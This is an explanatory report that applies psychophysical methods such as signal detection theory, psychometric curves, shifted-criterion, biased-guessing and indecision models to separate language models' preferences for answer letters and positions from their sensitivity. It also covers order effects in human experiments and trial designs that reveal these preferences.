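# Separating language models' preferences for answer letters and positions from their sensitivity

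## Sensitivity, response bias and the way a language model chooses an answer

When a person picks one of several listed answers, the choice depends on the evidence, meaning what the person knows or perceives about the options, and on a standing preference for one response over another, regardless of what the responses stand for on that occasion. Examples of such a preference are a tendency to press the left button or to name the first of two sounds. Psychophysicists, who measure how judgments depend on stimuli, use the word *sensitivity* for how strongly answers follow the evidence and *response bias* for the standing preference. The preference is easiest to see when the options are identical. In *Human Decision Making Based on Variations in Internal Noise*, listeners compared three intervals that all held the same sound. They chose the first 37.65% of the time, the second 33.75% and the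 third 28.60%, and 15 of the 17 listeners had a preference of this sort.

Similarly, many large language models, the programs behind chatbots, lean toward an answer in a multiple-choice question because of its letter or its place in the list. *Letter bias* is a preference for an answer symbol such as "A", wherever it appears. *Position bias* is a preference for a place in the list, whatever symbol appears there. *Choice bias* covers both. Some researchers call choice bias "selection bias" and letter bias "token bias". *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal multiple-choice questions, distinguishes letter bias from position bias and reports that on its items the preference depended primarily on place and secondarily on symbol. An ordinary question cannot separate the two biases because A always comes first. They also cannot be separated by a test like the one in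 *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), which put the correct answer in each of the places (A) to (D) but kept the same letter at each place.

### The forced-choice task and the psychometric function

In a two-alternative forced-choice task, the observer gets two alternatives on each trial, exactly one of which is the target, and must choose one even when unsure. In the classic version, a faint light appears in one of two brief intervals and the observer reports which. The experimenter varies the light's strength from trial to trial and records how the answers change.

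The resulting graph is a psychometric function, or psychometric curve. It plots the frequency of a particular response against the strength of the stimulus, and is usually S-shaped. Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, recounts one standard explanation, which is that the observer's internal representation of the stimulus is noisy, so a stimulus near the boundary is sometimes represented on the wrong side of it.

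Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, write the curve in a form that many laboratories use:

ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)F(x)

Here x is the strength of the stimulus, ψ(x) is the probability of a correct answer, and F is an S-shaped function that climbs from 0 to 1, such as the logistic function or the cumulative normal distribution. Four numbers describe the curve:

- The location is its place along the horizontal axis. Experimenters usually give it as a threshold, the strength at which F reaches one half.
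- The slope is the steepness of F at that point.
- The guess rate γ is the floor, the success rate when the stimulus carries no information.
- The lapse rate λ is the share of errors that remains however strong the stimulus is, because observers blink or press the wrong key.

With γ = 0.5 and λ = 0.02 the curve runs from 50% to 98% correct, and at the threshold the observer is right 74% of the time.

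Wichmann and Hill regard γ and λ as nuisance parameters, of little scientific interest in themselves, but a wrong value for either can distort the fitted slope. In their illustration, an observer completes six blocks of about 50 trials and has a perfect score in the last block until its final trial, when the observer blinks, guesses and gets it wrong. With λ fixed at zero, that single error cuts the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. Letting λ vary between 0 and 0.06 gives a slope of 1.062 despite the error.

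The guess rate, γ, can mislead in a similar way, and this problem matters more for multiple-choice questions. Researchers conventionally fix γ at 1/m for m options, so it is 0.5 for two. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* gives the usual justification, that a forced-choice task with randomly ordered stimuli can count as free of decision bias. Random order ensures that pure guessing averages 50% correct overall, but accuracy can still differ between the two orders. *Similar contrast sensitivity functions measured using psychophysics and optokinetic nystagmus* describes this problem in a task where people report whether a pattern moves left or right. Someone who favours "right" when guessing will be correct more than half the time on rightward patterns and correspondingly less often on leftward ones. If the data are split by direction,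 one curve has a floor above 0.5 and the other has a floor below it.

The same data can be plotted in a second way, which Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015) call "unwrapped" in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*. The horizontal axis shows signed evidence, from strongly in favour of one alternative to strongly in favour of the other, and the vertical axis shows the probability of choosing one particular alternative. Lapses aside, this curve runs from 0 to 1 and has no guessing floor. A bias shifts the curve sideways, so the *point of subjective equality*, the evidence level at which both responses are equally likely, is no longer at zero. Signed evidence suits language models because a question about two options has no natural "stimulus absent" condition.

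Lesmes and colleagues point out that forced choice, which psychophysicists long favoured because they thought it immune to bias, is unbiased only if the observer is equally likely to name either interval when neither contains a signal. Otherwise each interval has its own psychometric curve, and accuracy in the favoured interval overstates what the observer can detect. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011), a reanalysis of published data, reports that such order effects are strong and prevalent in people. Drawing on earlier work by Ulrich and Vorberg, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana add in *Improving the estimation of psychometric functions in 2AFC discrimination tasks* that the curves for "test stimulus first" and "test stimulus second" may differ in location, slope or both. If only the location differs, the bias does not affect sensitivity and the analysis is fairly easy, but if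 the slopes differ too, there is no single sensitivity to recover.

### Sensitivity and criterion in signal detection theory

Signal detection theory separates the two quantities with a simple model. Suppose that an observer must say "yes" or "no" to the question whether a signal was present. Every trial produces some amount of internal evidence. On signal trials that amount follows a normal distribution with mean d'/2, on noise trials one with mean −d'/2, and both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. The observer says "yes" whenever the evidence exceeds a criterion c. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) writes out what follows for the hit rate H, the share of "yes" answers on signal trials, and the false-alarm rate FA, their share on noise trials:

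H = Φ(d'/2 − c) and FA = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With z for its inverse, the two equations turn round into the estimators that Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, and many others teach:

d' = z(H) − z(FA) and c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

d' is the distance between the two distributions in units of their spread, and c is the position of the observer's threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A negative c means the observer is inclined to say "yes".

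Percentage correct depends on both sensitivity and response bias, so two observers with different sensitivity can have the same score. For example, an observer with 93.3% hits and 69.1% false alarms has z(H) = 1.5 and z(FA) = 0.5, which gives d' = 1 and c = −1. This observer separates signal from noise moderately well but says "yes" far too often. According to a University of Birmingham handout, the proportion correct with equal numbers of signal and noise trials is 0.5 + (H − FA)/2. For this observer, it is 62.1%. If the criterion moves to the midpoint while d' stays at 1, hits fall to 69.1%, false alarms fall to 30.9%, and accuracy rises to 69.1%. An unbiased observer with a d' of only 0.62 would get the same 62.1% as the biased observer.

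*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example from a benchmark that tests whether a language model calls an external software tool when it should. Two models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on cases that needed the tool and cases that did not), 0.65 and 0.64. One hardly ever called the tool and the other called it on most examples. They told the two kinds of case apart about equally well but needed opposite corrections. Where Dong and colleagues had a graded evidence score for every question, they fitted a logistic curve to the share of "yes" answers. They took its slope as the sensitivity and its crossing point as the criterion, which are the counterparts of d' and c on a psychometric curve.

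The scheme applies to a two-option question if "option A is correct" counts as the signal and "A" as the "yes" response. A preference for A then appears as a negative c. Lesmes and colleagues put accuracy at d' = 1 at about 76% in an unbiased two-interval task, compared with the 69.1% above. The observer in that task compares two samples of evidence instead of judging one, so d' values from the two kinds of task need conversion before they can be compared.

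A criterion also combines everything that makes a response more or less likely. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models their questions again with the wording reversed, so that "No" meant "act". In four of the models, the apparent caution was mostly a bias toward the word "No", while the other twelve stayed cautious. A shifted criterion is also only one account of bias. The older high-threshold theory, which *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold* presents alongside it, attributes bias to random guessing.

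### How a language model answers a lettered question

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a text, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, called the token's *logit*. The probability that a token comes next is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. To answer a question, the model either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to these probabilities.

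Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, used a simple lettered question: which of two cities has the higher population? The prompt listed one city as A and the other as B, and instructed the model to reply with exactly one letter. At the point where the reply would begin, they subtracted the logit of the token "B" from the logit of the token "A". The difference is the *log-odds* of answering A rather than B. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, because their common denominator cancels.

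Suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.60 and "B" a probability of 0.22, with the remaining 0.18 spread over other tokens. The log-odds of A over B are ln(0.60/0.22), or about 1, and A has 73% of the probability shared by the two letters. An experimenter who can see the model's probabilities gets this figure from one pass over one prompt. To estimate the same figure for a human observer, the experimenter would have to ask the same question repeatedly without the person remembering it, and after a hundred repetitions the estimate would still have a standard error of more than four percentage points.

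The log-odds also keep information that the answer alone loses. A strongly biased model may answer "A" to every question in a set, which makes its sensitivity impossible to estimate from the answers, but its log-odds for A may still be higher when A is correct. Laubrock (2026) relied on this in *Represented but misread*, where he asked models whether German texts came from a human or an AI. He used the difference between the log probabilities of the two answer words as the decision variable. He computed d' from how well this difference ranked the texts, and c from the answers it implied at a threshold of zero. He notes that a preference for one answer word shifts the criterion equally for all texts, so it cannot push sensitivity below chance. A negative d', which several of his models had, therefore means that the model treats the evidence as support for the wrong answer.

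In the same study, Laubrock took two steps that apply to letters as well as words. He added up the probabilities of each answer's spellings with and without a leading space, since a model treats these as different tokens. He also excluded from his inferential comparisons any condition in which the two answers together held less than 30% of the probability. The ratio between two answers that the model was unlikely to give is weak evidence about how it chooses.

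The sampling temperature T is a constant that divides all logits before they become probabilities. For a one-letter answer, this divides the log-odds by T, so it flattens or sharpens the whole curve and scales slope and bias together rather than changing bias alone. When the model writes out a free answer, temperature can change the answer itself. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that temperature did not act as a pure shift of criterion in 168,000 trials with three models. As T increased from 0.1 to 2.0, the criterion moved, but the area under the ROC curve, a measure of sensitivity, also rose by 0.071 to 0.146, and accuracy fell. All log-odds from here on are at T = 1.

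### What takes the place of stimulus strength and noise

A human observer who sees the same faint light twice experiences it differently each time, and this variation makes the psychometric curve rise gradually. A language model computes the same logits whenever it receives the same prompt. If it always gives its more probable answer, then on a single item it switches from never choosing a given answer to always choosing it at one point on the evidence axis.

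Kumaran and colleagues restored the variation by changing the items. In their visual tasks, for models that also accept images, they fixed the strength of the stimulus, such as the difference in size between two circles. They then made many pictures at that strength that differed in irrelevant details, such as the exact position of each circle. These details shift the model's logits slightly up or down. Across a set of such pictures, the shifts have the same effect as sensory noise across a person's repeated trials, and the curve becomes smooth again.

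The experimenter has less control with cities. Kumaran and colleagues ran 50,000 comparisons and measured the strength of the evidence as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two populations. What a model has learned about a city depends on much besides its population, so pairs with the same ratio produced widely different logits. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, chose correctly only 61.8% of the time, and its choices followed the population ratio weakly, yet its average logit difference still rose roughly in a straight line with the ratio. The model was equally likely to choose either city when the logarithm was −0.79, meaning that the city under B was about 1.7 times as large as the city under A. Because A was always listed first, this could be a preference for the letter, for the first position, or for both.

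A shallow curve of choices against population may mean that the model responds weakly to what it knows, or that population is a poor stand-in for what it knows. The slope depends on the chosen scale and items as well as on the model, so it is safest to compare slopes only where the scale and items stay the same. None of this requires a language model to have anything like sensations. Cacioli describes signal detection theory as a framework for measuring separate components of performance, with no claim about how the model works inside, and the psychometric curve can be used in the same way.

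### An observer with known parameters

With a real model nobody knows the true sensitivity, so nobody can check whether a correction for bias has found it. A simulated observer avoids the difficulty. Let d be the evidence in favour of a target option over its rival, on the log-odds scale. The log-odds that the observer chooses the target are

d + 2 when the target is option A, listed first, and

d − 2 when the target is option B, listed second.

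Each extra unit of evidence raises the log-odds by 1 in both orders, so the observer's sensitivity, which is the slope, is 1. The choice bias equals two units of evidence in favour of the option labelled A and shown first. Because letter and position always go together here, the bias could come from either or both. The signed curve has guess and lapse rates of zero. The table gives the share of trials on which the observer chooses the target, calculated from the log-odds with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x).

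| Evidence d | Target is A | Target is B | Both orders, averaged | Same observer without bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 95.3% | 26.9% | 61.1% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 88.1% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 88.1% | 93.9% | 98.2% |

At d = 1 the target is the better option, and the observer picks it 95.3% of the time when it is A but only 26.9% of the time when it is B. The points of subjective equality are d = −2 when the target is A and d = 2 when it is B. With no evidence (d = 0), the observer picks the target 50% of the time on average across the two orders, as a guess rate of 0.5 assumes, but the rate in each order is far from 50%.

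The bias affects even d'. When the answers at d = 1 are scored with "A" as the "yes" response, the formula for d' gives 1.05 for the biased observer and 1.23 for the same observer without the bias, because the formula assumes normally distributed evidence and this observer follows a logistic curve. The slope on the log-odds scale is 1 in both cases, which makes it the more natural measure for a system whose answers come as log-odds.

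An experimenter who did not know how the observer was built would see only its answers. The observer's average score at d = 1 is 61.1%, whereas an unbiased observer would score 73.1%. Converting 61.1% back into log-odds gives 0.45 units of evidence instead of 1, so the experimenter needs another way to recover the slope of 1.

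## Three models of the bias: a shifted criterion, a biased guess and a changed sensitivity

Recovering the example observer's slope of 1 requires an assumption about how the preference for A combines with the evidence. The preference might add a fixed amount to the evidence for A, which is equivalent to a shifted criterion. The observer might instead ignore the options on some trials and make a biased guess. Or the observer might respond more steeply to the evidence in one order than in the other, which is a change in sensitivity. In all three cases the observer is more accurate when the correct option is A, so a difference in accuracy between the orders doesn't show which process is at work. A correction designed for one process can give the wrong sensitivity under another.

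### What each model predicts

As before, d is the evidence in favour of the target. Let a be the sensitivity and σ the logistic function.

With a shifted criterion, the log-odds of choosing the target are ad + b when the target is A and ad − b when it is B. Plotted against the evidence d, these are parallel lines 2b apart. In probabilities, the gap between the two orders is widest at d = 0 and narrows as the items get easier, because both curves approach 100%. For the example observer, with a = 1 and b = 2, the gap falls from 76 percentage points at d = 0 to 12 at d = 4 and 2 at d = 6.

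A biased guesser ignores the content with probability κ and then picks A with probability g. On all other trials the answer follows the evidence without bias. The probability of choosing the target is then

(1 − κ)σ(ad) + κg when the target is A, and

(1 − κ)σ(ad) + κ(1 − g) when the target is B.

Subtracting one from the other leaves κ(2g − 1). This does not depend on d, so the gap in probability is the same for the hardest items and the easiest. If κ = 0.2 and g = 0.9, the observer gets at most 98% right when the answer is A and 82% when it is B, however easy the questions are. Fitting the two orders separately makes the biased guesses look like two different lapse rates.

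If sensitivity itself depends on the order, the log-odds are a₁d when the target is A and a₂d when it is B. The lines meet at d = 0 and diverge from there. If the observer also has a shifted criterion, the gap in log-odds is 2b + (a₁ − a₂)d, and the lines cross where this equals zero.

The table compares the example observer with two others. The biased guesser, with κ = 0.762 and g = 1, reproduces the example observer's answers at d = 0. The third observer has no preference at d = 0 but slopes of 1.5 and 0.5. Each cell gives the share of trials on which the observer picks the target, first when the target is A and then when it is B.

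| Evidence d | Shifted criterion | Biased guess | Changed sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% / 11.9% | 88.1% / 11.9% | 50.0% / 50.0% |
| 1 | 95.3% / 26.9% | 93.6% / 17.4% | 81.8% / 62.2% |
| 2 | 98.2% / 50.0% | 97.2% / 21.0% | 95.3% / 73.1% |
| 4 | 99.8% / 88.1% | 99.6% / 23.4% | 99.8% / 88.1% |
| 6 | 100.0% / 98.2% | 99.9% / 23.8% | 100.0% / 95.3% |

The shifted criterion and the biased guess make the same predictions at d = 0, and the shifted criterion and the changed sensitivity make the same predictions at d = 4. An experimenter who tests only one level of difficulty can't choose between the three models. Items with no evidence and very easy items are the most informative, because the models' predictions differ most there.

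Assuming the wrong model distorts the estimate of sensitivity. Under a shifted criterion, averaging the log-odds from the two orders cancels b and leaves ad, the quantity the experimenter wants. The same calculation applied to the biased guesser gives 0.56, 1.10 and 2.13 where the true evidence is 1, 2 and 4. The experimenter would conclude that this observer's sensitivity is little more than half its real value.

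Unequal slopes also require some asymmetry between the options. When the target is A with evidence d, its rival is B with evidence −d, and choosing the target is the same as rejecting the rival. If the experimenter could just as well have called the rival the target, and each line has the same slope for positive and negative d, then a₁ must equal a₂. The slopes can differ only if the two options have different roles (for example, one is always a fixed standard) or if evidence for A affects the observer more than equally strong evidence for B. The third observer in the table is of the second kind. Its target is the correct answer, so d is never negative.

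### More than two options, and the guess rate

R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, proposed a choice rule that extends the shifted criterion to any number of options. Each response j has a bias weight β_j, and the option in that place has an evidence weight η_j. The probability of response j is

P(j) = β_j η_j / Σ β_k η_k

where the sum runs over all the options. The ratio between any two probabilities depends only on the weights of those two options. If η is the exponential of the evidence (scaled by a), the rule for two options gives log-odds of ad + ln(β_A/β_B) when the target is A. So b is the logarithm of the ratio of the bias weights, and the example observer's b = 2 means that A has about 7.4 times the weight of B.

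The step that turns a language model's logits into probabilities has the same form. If something in the model adds a constant to the logit of "A" regardless of what option A contains, the answers follow Luce's rule exactly. This is the best argument for starting with a shifted criterion in a language model, but it assumes that the added amount is constant, and that amount could just as well vary with the content.

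The rule also shows when it is safe to fix the guess rate at 1/m. With no evidence, all the η are equal, and the observer picks each letter in proportion to its bias weight. The floor of the curve is then the average of these guessing rates, weighted by how often each letter is correct. Suppose that an observer guesses A, B, C and D at rates of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The floor is 40% if the correct answer is always A and 10% if it is always D. With a balanced key, it is the average of the four rates, 25%, or 1/m. A key with the same skew as the guesses, 40/30/20/10, gives a floor of 30%.

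Suppose the experimenter fixes γ at 0.25 anyway and the correct answer is always A. An observer who knows nothing scores 40%, which the equation for the curve converts to (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.20, a fifth of the way from the assumed guessing rate to a perfect score. If the correct answer is always D, the same observer scores 10%, which is below the curve's minimum of 25%.

A balanced key corrects the floor of the pooled curve, but the curve still rises too slowly. If the correct option has an evidence weight of e² and each wrong option has a weight of 1, the biased observer is right 83.1% of the time when the answer is A, 76.0% when it is B, 64.9% when it is C and 45.1% when it is D. The average is 67.3%, whereas an unbiased observer with the same evidence would reach 71.1%.

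In a task with two intervals in time, each interval likewise has its own floor if the observer is biased. Lesmes and colleagues illustrate the effect of bias with a yes-no task, in which one sensitivity function combined with three criteria produces three different psychometric curves. The criteria have false-alarm rates of 2.5%, 10% and 40%, and at the stimulus strength where d' = 1 they yield "yes" answers 17%, 39% and 77% of the time. An experimenter who defined the threshold as the strength that elicits "yes" half the time would report three thresholds for the same sensitivity.

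### Order effects in people

Gustav Fechner, who founded psychophysics, met this problem in the 1850s when he had people compare lifted weights. The order of lifting changed the results far more than chance could explain, and the size of the effect varied between sessions with the same person. *The Do's and Don'ts of Psychophysical Methods for Interpretability of Psychometric Functions* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2019) reviews how later researchers handled this "constant error". Some always had observers lift the standard weight first, which kept the error constant without removing it. Around the 1980s it became customary to randomise the order and pool all the answers into one curve, which hid the effect.

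Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, reanalysed 17 experiments from three laboratories. They found little evidence for the common beliefs that the two-interval task is free of bias and that its structure doesn't affect sensitivity. The sensitivity finding is about the format as a whole, so it doesn't show that people are more sensitive in one interval than in the other.

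They also ran their own experiment, comparing the two-interval task with two yes-no judgments in a row at the same timing. It tested the standard difference model, in which the observer subtracts the evidence in one interval from the evidence in the other and answers according to the result. Subtraction doubles the distance between the two means but increases the noise only by a factor of √2, so d' should be √2 times as large as in a yes-no task. This is why accuracy at d' = 1 is higher in the two-interval task, as mentioned earlier. Yeshurun and colleagues rejected the predicted √2 ratio for their own data.

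Some of their conclusions may be wrong. In *Testing Equivalence with Repeated Measures*, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2011) reanalysed data Carrasco had shared with them from a test of the difference model. They argued that a misuse of regression had led to conclusions the data contradict. The dispute is about how to explain two-interval performance, and García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana themselves report strong order effects in other published data.

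Rolf Ulrich and Dirk Vorberg, whose fitting method keeps the two orders separate, named two kinds of order effect. A Type A effect shifts the location of the curve, as a changed criterion would. A Type B effect changes its slope. *Effects of stimulus order on discrimination sensitivity for short and long durations* (Bausenhart, Dyjas and Ulrich, 2015) reports both effects in people who judged which of two noise bursts lasted longer, when one had a fixed duration and the other varied. The study measured sensitivity by the difference limen, roughly the change in duration that takes an observer from 50% to 75% "longer" answers, so a large value means a shallow curve.

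In the first experiment, 24 people heard the two bursts one second apart. The difference limen averaged 85 milliseconds when the varying burst came first and 56 when it came second, so the curve was about one and a half times as steep in the second case. The location of the curve didn't differ reliably between orders. A second experiment tested 24 new people with a standard of 100 milliseconds and a pause of either 1,000 or 300 milliseconds. With the shorter pause, the slope difference almost disappeared, while the tendency to judge the first burst longer became stronger. A single mechanism that always changed slope and location together couldn't easily produce this result.

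Bausenhart and colleagues explain the slope difference by proposing that listeners update an internal reference from trial to trial. This reference blends the first burst with a memory of earlier ones, and the listener compares the second burst with it. Blending dilutes variation in the first burst, so the curve is shallower when the varying burst comes first. This account allows the effect to disappear but not to reverse. Other researchers have reported reversals for very short sounds, but Bausenhart and colleagues looked for them and found none.

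A language model would show a Type B effect, even without this mechanism, if it drew more information from the text in one place in the list than from the text in another.

### The case for a shifted criterion

If the bias is only a shifted criterion, the same person should show the same sensitivity in tasks that encourage different criteria. Lesmes and colleagues tested people in a plain yes-no task, a yes-no task with cues to be lax or strict, a version that allowed "not sure", and a two-interval task. The stimulus strength at which d' reached 1 agreed across the tasks, with mean differences below 0.5 decibels, or about 12% in stimulus strength. The evidence comes from comparing the tasks, because the model fitted to the cued task assumes the same sensitivity function for both instructions and so couldn't have revealed a change.

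*Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* (Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner, 2019) tested all three models on the same people. Participants saw a striped patch tilted by up to two degrees from horizontal and pressed a key to say whether it pointed up or down. On some trials they imagined a reference point to the right of the patch, and on others to the left. Changing the side reverses which key is correct for a given tilt, because a patch that points down on its right side points up on its left.

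A person who likes the "down" key will then report too many clockwise tilts with one reference and too few with the other, whereas a person who misperceives the horizontal will make the same error with both. With only one reference, the two causes cannot be separated, because the location of the curve depends on the difference between them. With two references, half the distance between the curves gives the preference for a key, and their midpoint gives the misperception. Swapping the two options in a multiple-choice question works the same way. The example observer's points of subjective equality are −2 and 2, so the observer has a choice bias of 2 and no preference for the content of either option.

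Across two experiments, 30 of the 32 participants misperceived the orientation to some degree, and 15 also preferred a key. The first experiment supplied 34 data sets, two from each of 17 people. A shifted criterion described the key preferences well. Adding a parameter for pressing a favoured key regardless of the stimulus did not significantly improve the fit in any data set. The slopes for the two references were equal in 28 data sets and differed in the other six. Linares and colleagues suggest that attending to a different part of the visual field may have changed how precisely people saw the patch in those six.

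So the shifted criterion did best, with a change of sensitivity in about one data set in six. The evidence against biased guessing is weaker than it looks from a score of zero out of 34, because each participant gave only about 30 answers for each orientation and reference. A rate near 95% estimated from 30 answers has a standard error of four percentage points, so guesses on a few trials in a hundred could easily go unnoticed, though not guessing as frequent as in the table's example, where only about 24% of answers are right on easy items when the answer is B.

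### Guessing only when undecided

The biased guesser described so far guesses as often on easy items as on hard ones, which is strange. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana propose a more plausible kind of guessing. They point out that experimenters routinely tell people to guess when they are unsure, but signal detection theory does not allow for an unsure observer, because the evidence always falls on one side of the criterion or the other. People can also report that two stimuli seem equal, which would be impossible with a single criterion.

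The indecision model has two boundaries instead. If the evidence falls below the lower boundary, the observer chooses one stimulus, and if it exceeds the upper one, the observer chooses the other. In between, the observer is undecided and, if the task doesn't allow "undecided" as an answer, guesses, possibly with a preference. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) sets out the model in full.

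The model is easy to write for the observers in this report. Suppose that the evidence varies from trial to trial with logistic noise, that sensitivity is 1, and that the observer is undecided whenever the evidence lies between −w and w. The observer picks the target outright with probability σ(d − w) and is undecided with probability σ(d + w) − σ(d − w). If an undecided observer says "A" with probability ξ, the probability of choosing the target is

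ξσ(d + w) + (1 − ξ)σ(d − w) when the target is A, and

(1 − ξ)σ(d + w) + ξσ(d − w) when the target is B.

This observer is rarely undecided on easy items, so the gap between the orders closes as d grows, as it does with a shifted criterion. With w = 2 and ξ = 1, the two expressions become σ(d + 2) and σ(d − 2), the same as for the example observer. One person might have a firm opinion on every trial and a criterion two units off centre, while another might be undecided over a range of four units and always say "A" in that range. Their two-response answers would have the same probabilities, so more trials would not tell them apart.

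With ξ between 0 and 1, the choice of model affects the estimate of sensitivity. For w = 2 and ξ = 0.75, the log-odds curve for either order has a slope of 0.49 at d = 0, although the underlying sensitivity is 1. The slope returns to 1 for very easy items. Someone who fits a shifted criterion to data from the middle of the range will mistake indecision for poor sensitivity. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* reports this problem in real data, where the two models fit equally well but give meaningfully different estimates of the sensory parameters.

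García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana give an example in which two people compared the lengths of vertical and horizontal lines, which are known to look different in length even when they are equal. A model that allowed for indecision fitted the two-response data about equally well with or without this illusion. A model that didn't allow for indecision fitted only if it included the illusion. When the same two people could also answer "undecided", the version without the illusion fitted badly, as it should. In simulations of 2,000 observers, with 40 trials at each of 11 levels in each order, the three-response data recovered the boundaries of the undecided range well, but the two-response data did so poorly.

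It is less clear that indecision can replace the shifted criterion. *The difference model with guessing explains interval bias* (2010) describes a detection experiment that recorded guesses separately, and reports that the interval bias disappeared when those guesses were excluded. But García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana later refitted contrast-detection data from three people who could also answer "undecided", and the curves for the two orders coincided for only one of them. The curves were displaced for the other two people, in opposite directions. The later version of the model accommodates this by letting the undecided range lie off centre, which amounts to shifting the criterion.

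Linares and colleagues compared the models on the 19 data sets in which people preferred a key. The Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, favoured the plain shifted criterion in 18 of them. A simpler indecision model with a centred range did worse in all 19. The shifted criterion therefore describes the answers more economically, but data with only two possible responses can't establish that the participants were never undecided.

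For a language model, the obvious counterpart of the third response is an extra option such as "cannot tell". That option would need its own letter and position, so the model could favor or avoid it for reasons unrelated to indecision.

### Catch trials

An observer with no apparent preference between two places may still be sensitive to only one of them. *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects* (Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2013) describes an observer who must say at which of two places a stimulus appeared. The observer sees well at place 1 and is blind at place 2, but scores high at both by answering "2" whenever nothing shows up at place 1. In the same way, a language model that could judge only option A, and answered "B" whenever A looked wrong, would do well on questions whose answer is B.

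Catch trials, which contain no stimulus and where the correct response is to withhold an answer, reveal guessing because an observer who is only guessing "2" will keep doing so. In the model that Sridharan and colleagues built for such tasks, each place has its own sensitivity and its own criterion. The observer picks the place where the evidence exceeds the criterion by the largest margin, or makes no response if the evidence doesn't exceed the criterion anywhere. A lower criterion at one place is a bias toward it. In their simulations, analyses that ignored either the bias or the catch trials gave systematically wrong estimates of sensitivity.

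A separate yes-no model for each place would not work, because the evidence may exceed the criterion at both places on the same trial, but the observer can give only one answer. In the joint model, choosing the largest margin gives Luce's formula exactly if the observer must always respond and the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve) instead of a normal one. The bias weight for a criterion c is then e^−c.

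In *Distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects in multialternative detection tasks* (2014), the same group found that the model also fitted García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana's published three-response data. The group proposed sensory noise and competition between the stimuli as alternative or additional causes of the observers' responses. Adding a third response therefore rules out some explanations that two-response data leave open, but the indecision model isn't the only one left.

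## Designing trials that reveal letter and position preferences

Telling the three models apart requires a language model's answers to questions in more than one option order and at more than one level of difficulty. The crudest way to change the order is to move every correct answer to the same letter and score the language model again. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) did this in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* with MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. Meta's llama-30B got 53.1% right with the questions as published, 68.2% with every correct answer at A and 41.2% with every one at D. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo ranged from 60.9% (at D) to 74.2% (at C). With every correct answer at A, llama-30B beat gpt-3.5-turbo, which it had trailed by 14 points on the questions as published.

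The study tested 20 models, all now long out of date, on three benchmarks and found preferences throughout. Even models from the same family, trained on the same data, did not prefer the same letter. Moving all the answers at once shows that a preference exists and roughly how large it is, but the total score doesn't show which questions changed, so a psychometric curve needs a more careful set of trials.

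### Choosing the orders

There are n! ways to order n options. The usual designs run each question in one, two, n or all of them.

| Design | Runs per question with 2, 4 and 10 options | What it balances |
|---|---|---|
| One random shuffle | 1, 1, 1 | The place of the correct answer, on average over many questions |
| An order and its reversal | 2, 2, 2 | Each option between two mirrored places |
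| Cyclic orders | 2, 4, 10 | Every option in every place once |
| All orders | 2, 24, 3,628,800 | Every option in every place, with every arrangement of the others |

With two options, the last three designs are all the same simple swap.

Shuffling the options once requires no extra trials and keeps an uneven answer key from rewarding a letter or position preference. Published keys can be uneven. In the Ukrainian judicial exam that *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* analyses, the correct answer is at A in 28.9% of items and at D in 21.5%. When a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, saw the options without the question, it picked A 92% of the time and scored 29.2%. That score looks better than chance, but it comes almost entirely from the key's surplus of A answers.

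But after one shuffle, each item has appeared in only one order, and the orders balance only on average. To estimate the slope correctly, the order has to vary independently of the strength of the evidence. Suppose the target is B on all the hard items (d = 1) and A on all the easy ones (d = 4). The example observer's log-odds of choosing the target are then −1 and 6, which gives a slope of 2.33. If the letters are swapped, the log-odds are 3 and 2 and the slope is −0.33, so the observer seems to get worse as the evidence gets stronger. The true slope is 1 in both cases. Random shuffling makes such extremes unlikely, but with ten items per level, the bias still shifts each level's average log-odds with a standard deviation of about 0.63. Running every item in both orders removes this error completely.

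With four options, reversing the order is a poor substitute for rotating each option through all four positions. An option that starts at A appears only at A and D, so a preference for the outer positions over the inner ones affects it equally in both orders and goes undetected.

Cyclic ordering repeatedly moves the first option to the end until every option has appeared in every position. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) illustrates this with a question about what would be most useful at home in a power failure. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, chose "flashlights and extra batteries" in all four orders. A compressed copy with 4-bit weights answered A in all four. In the one order that listed the flashlights at A, the copy's answer was correct and indistinguishable from the original model's.

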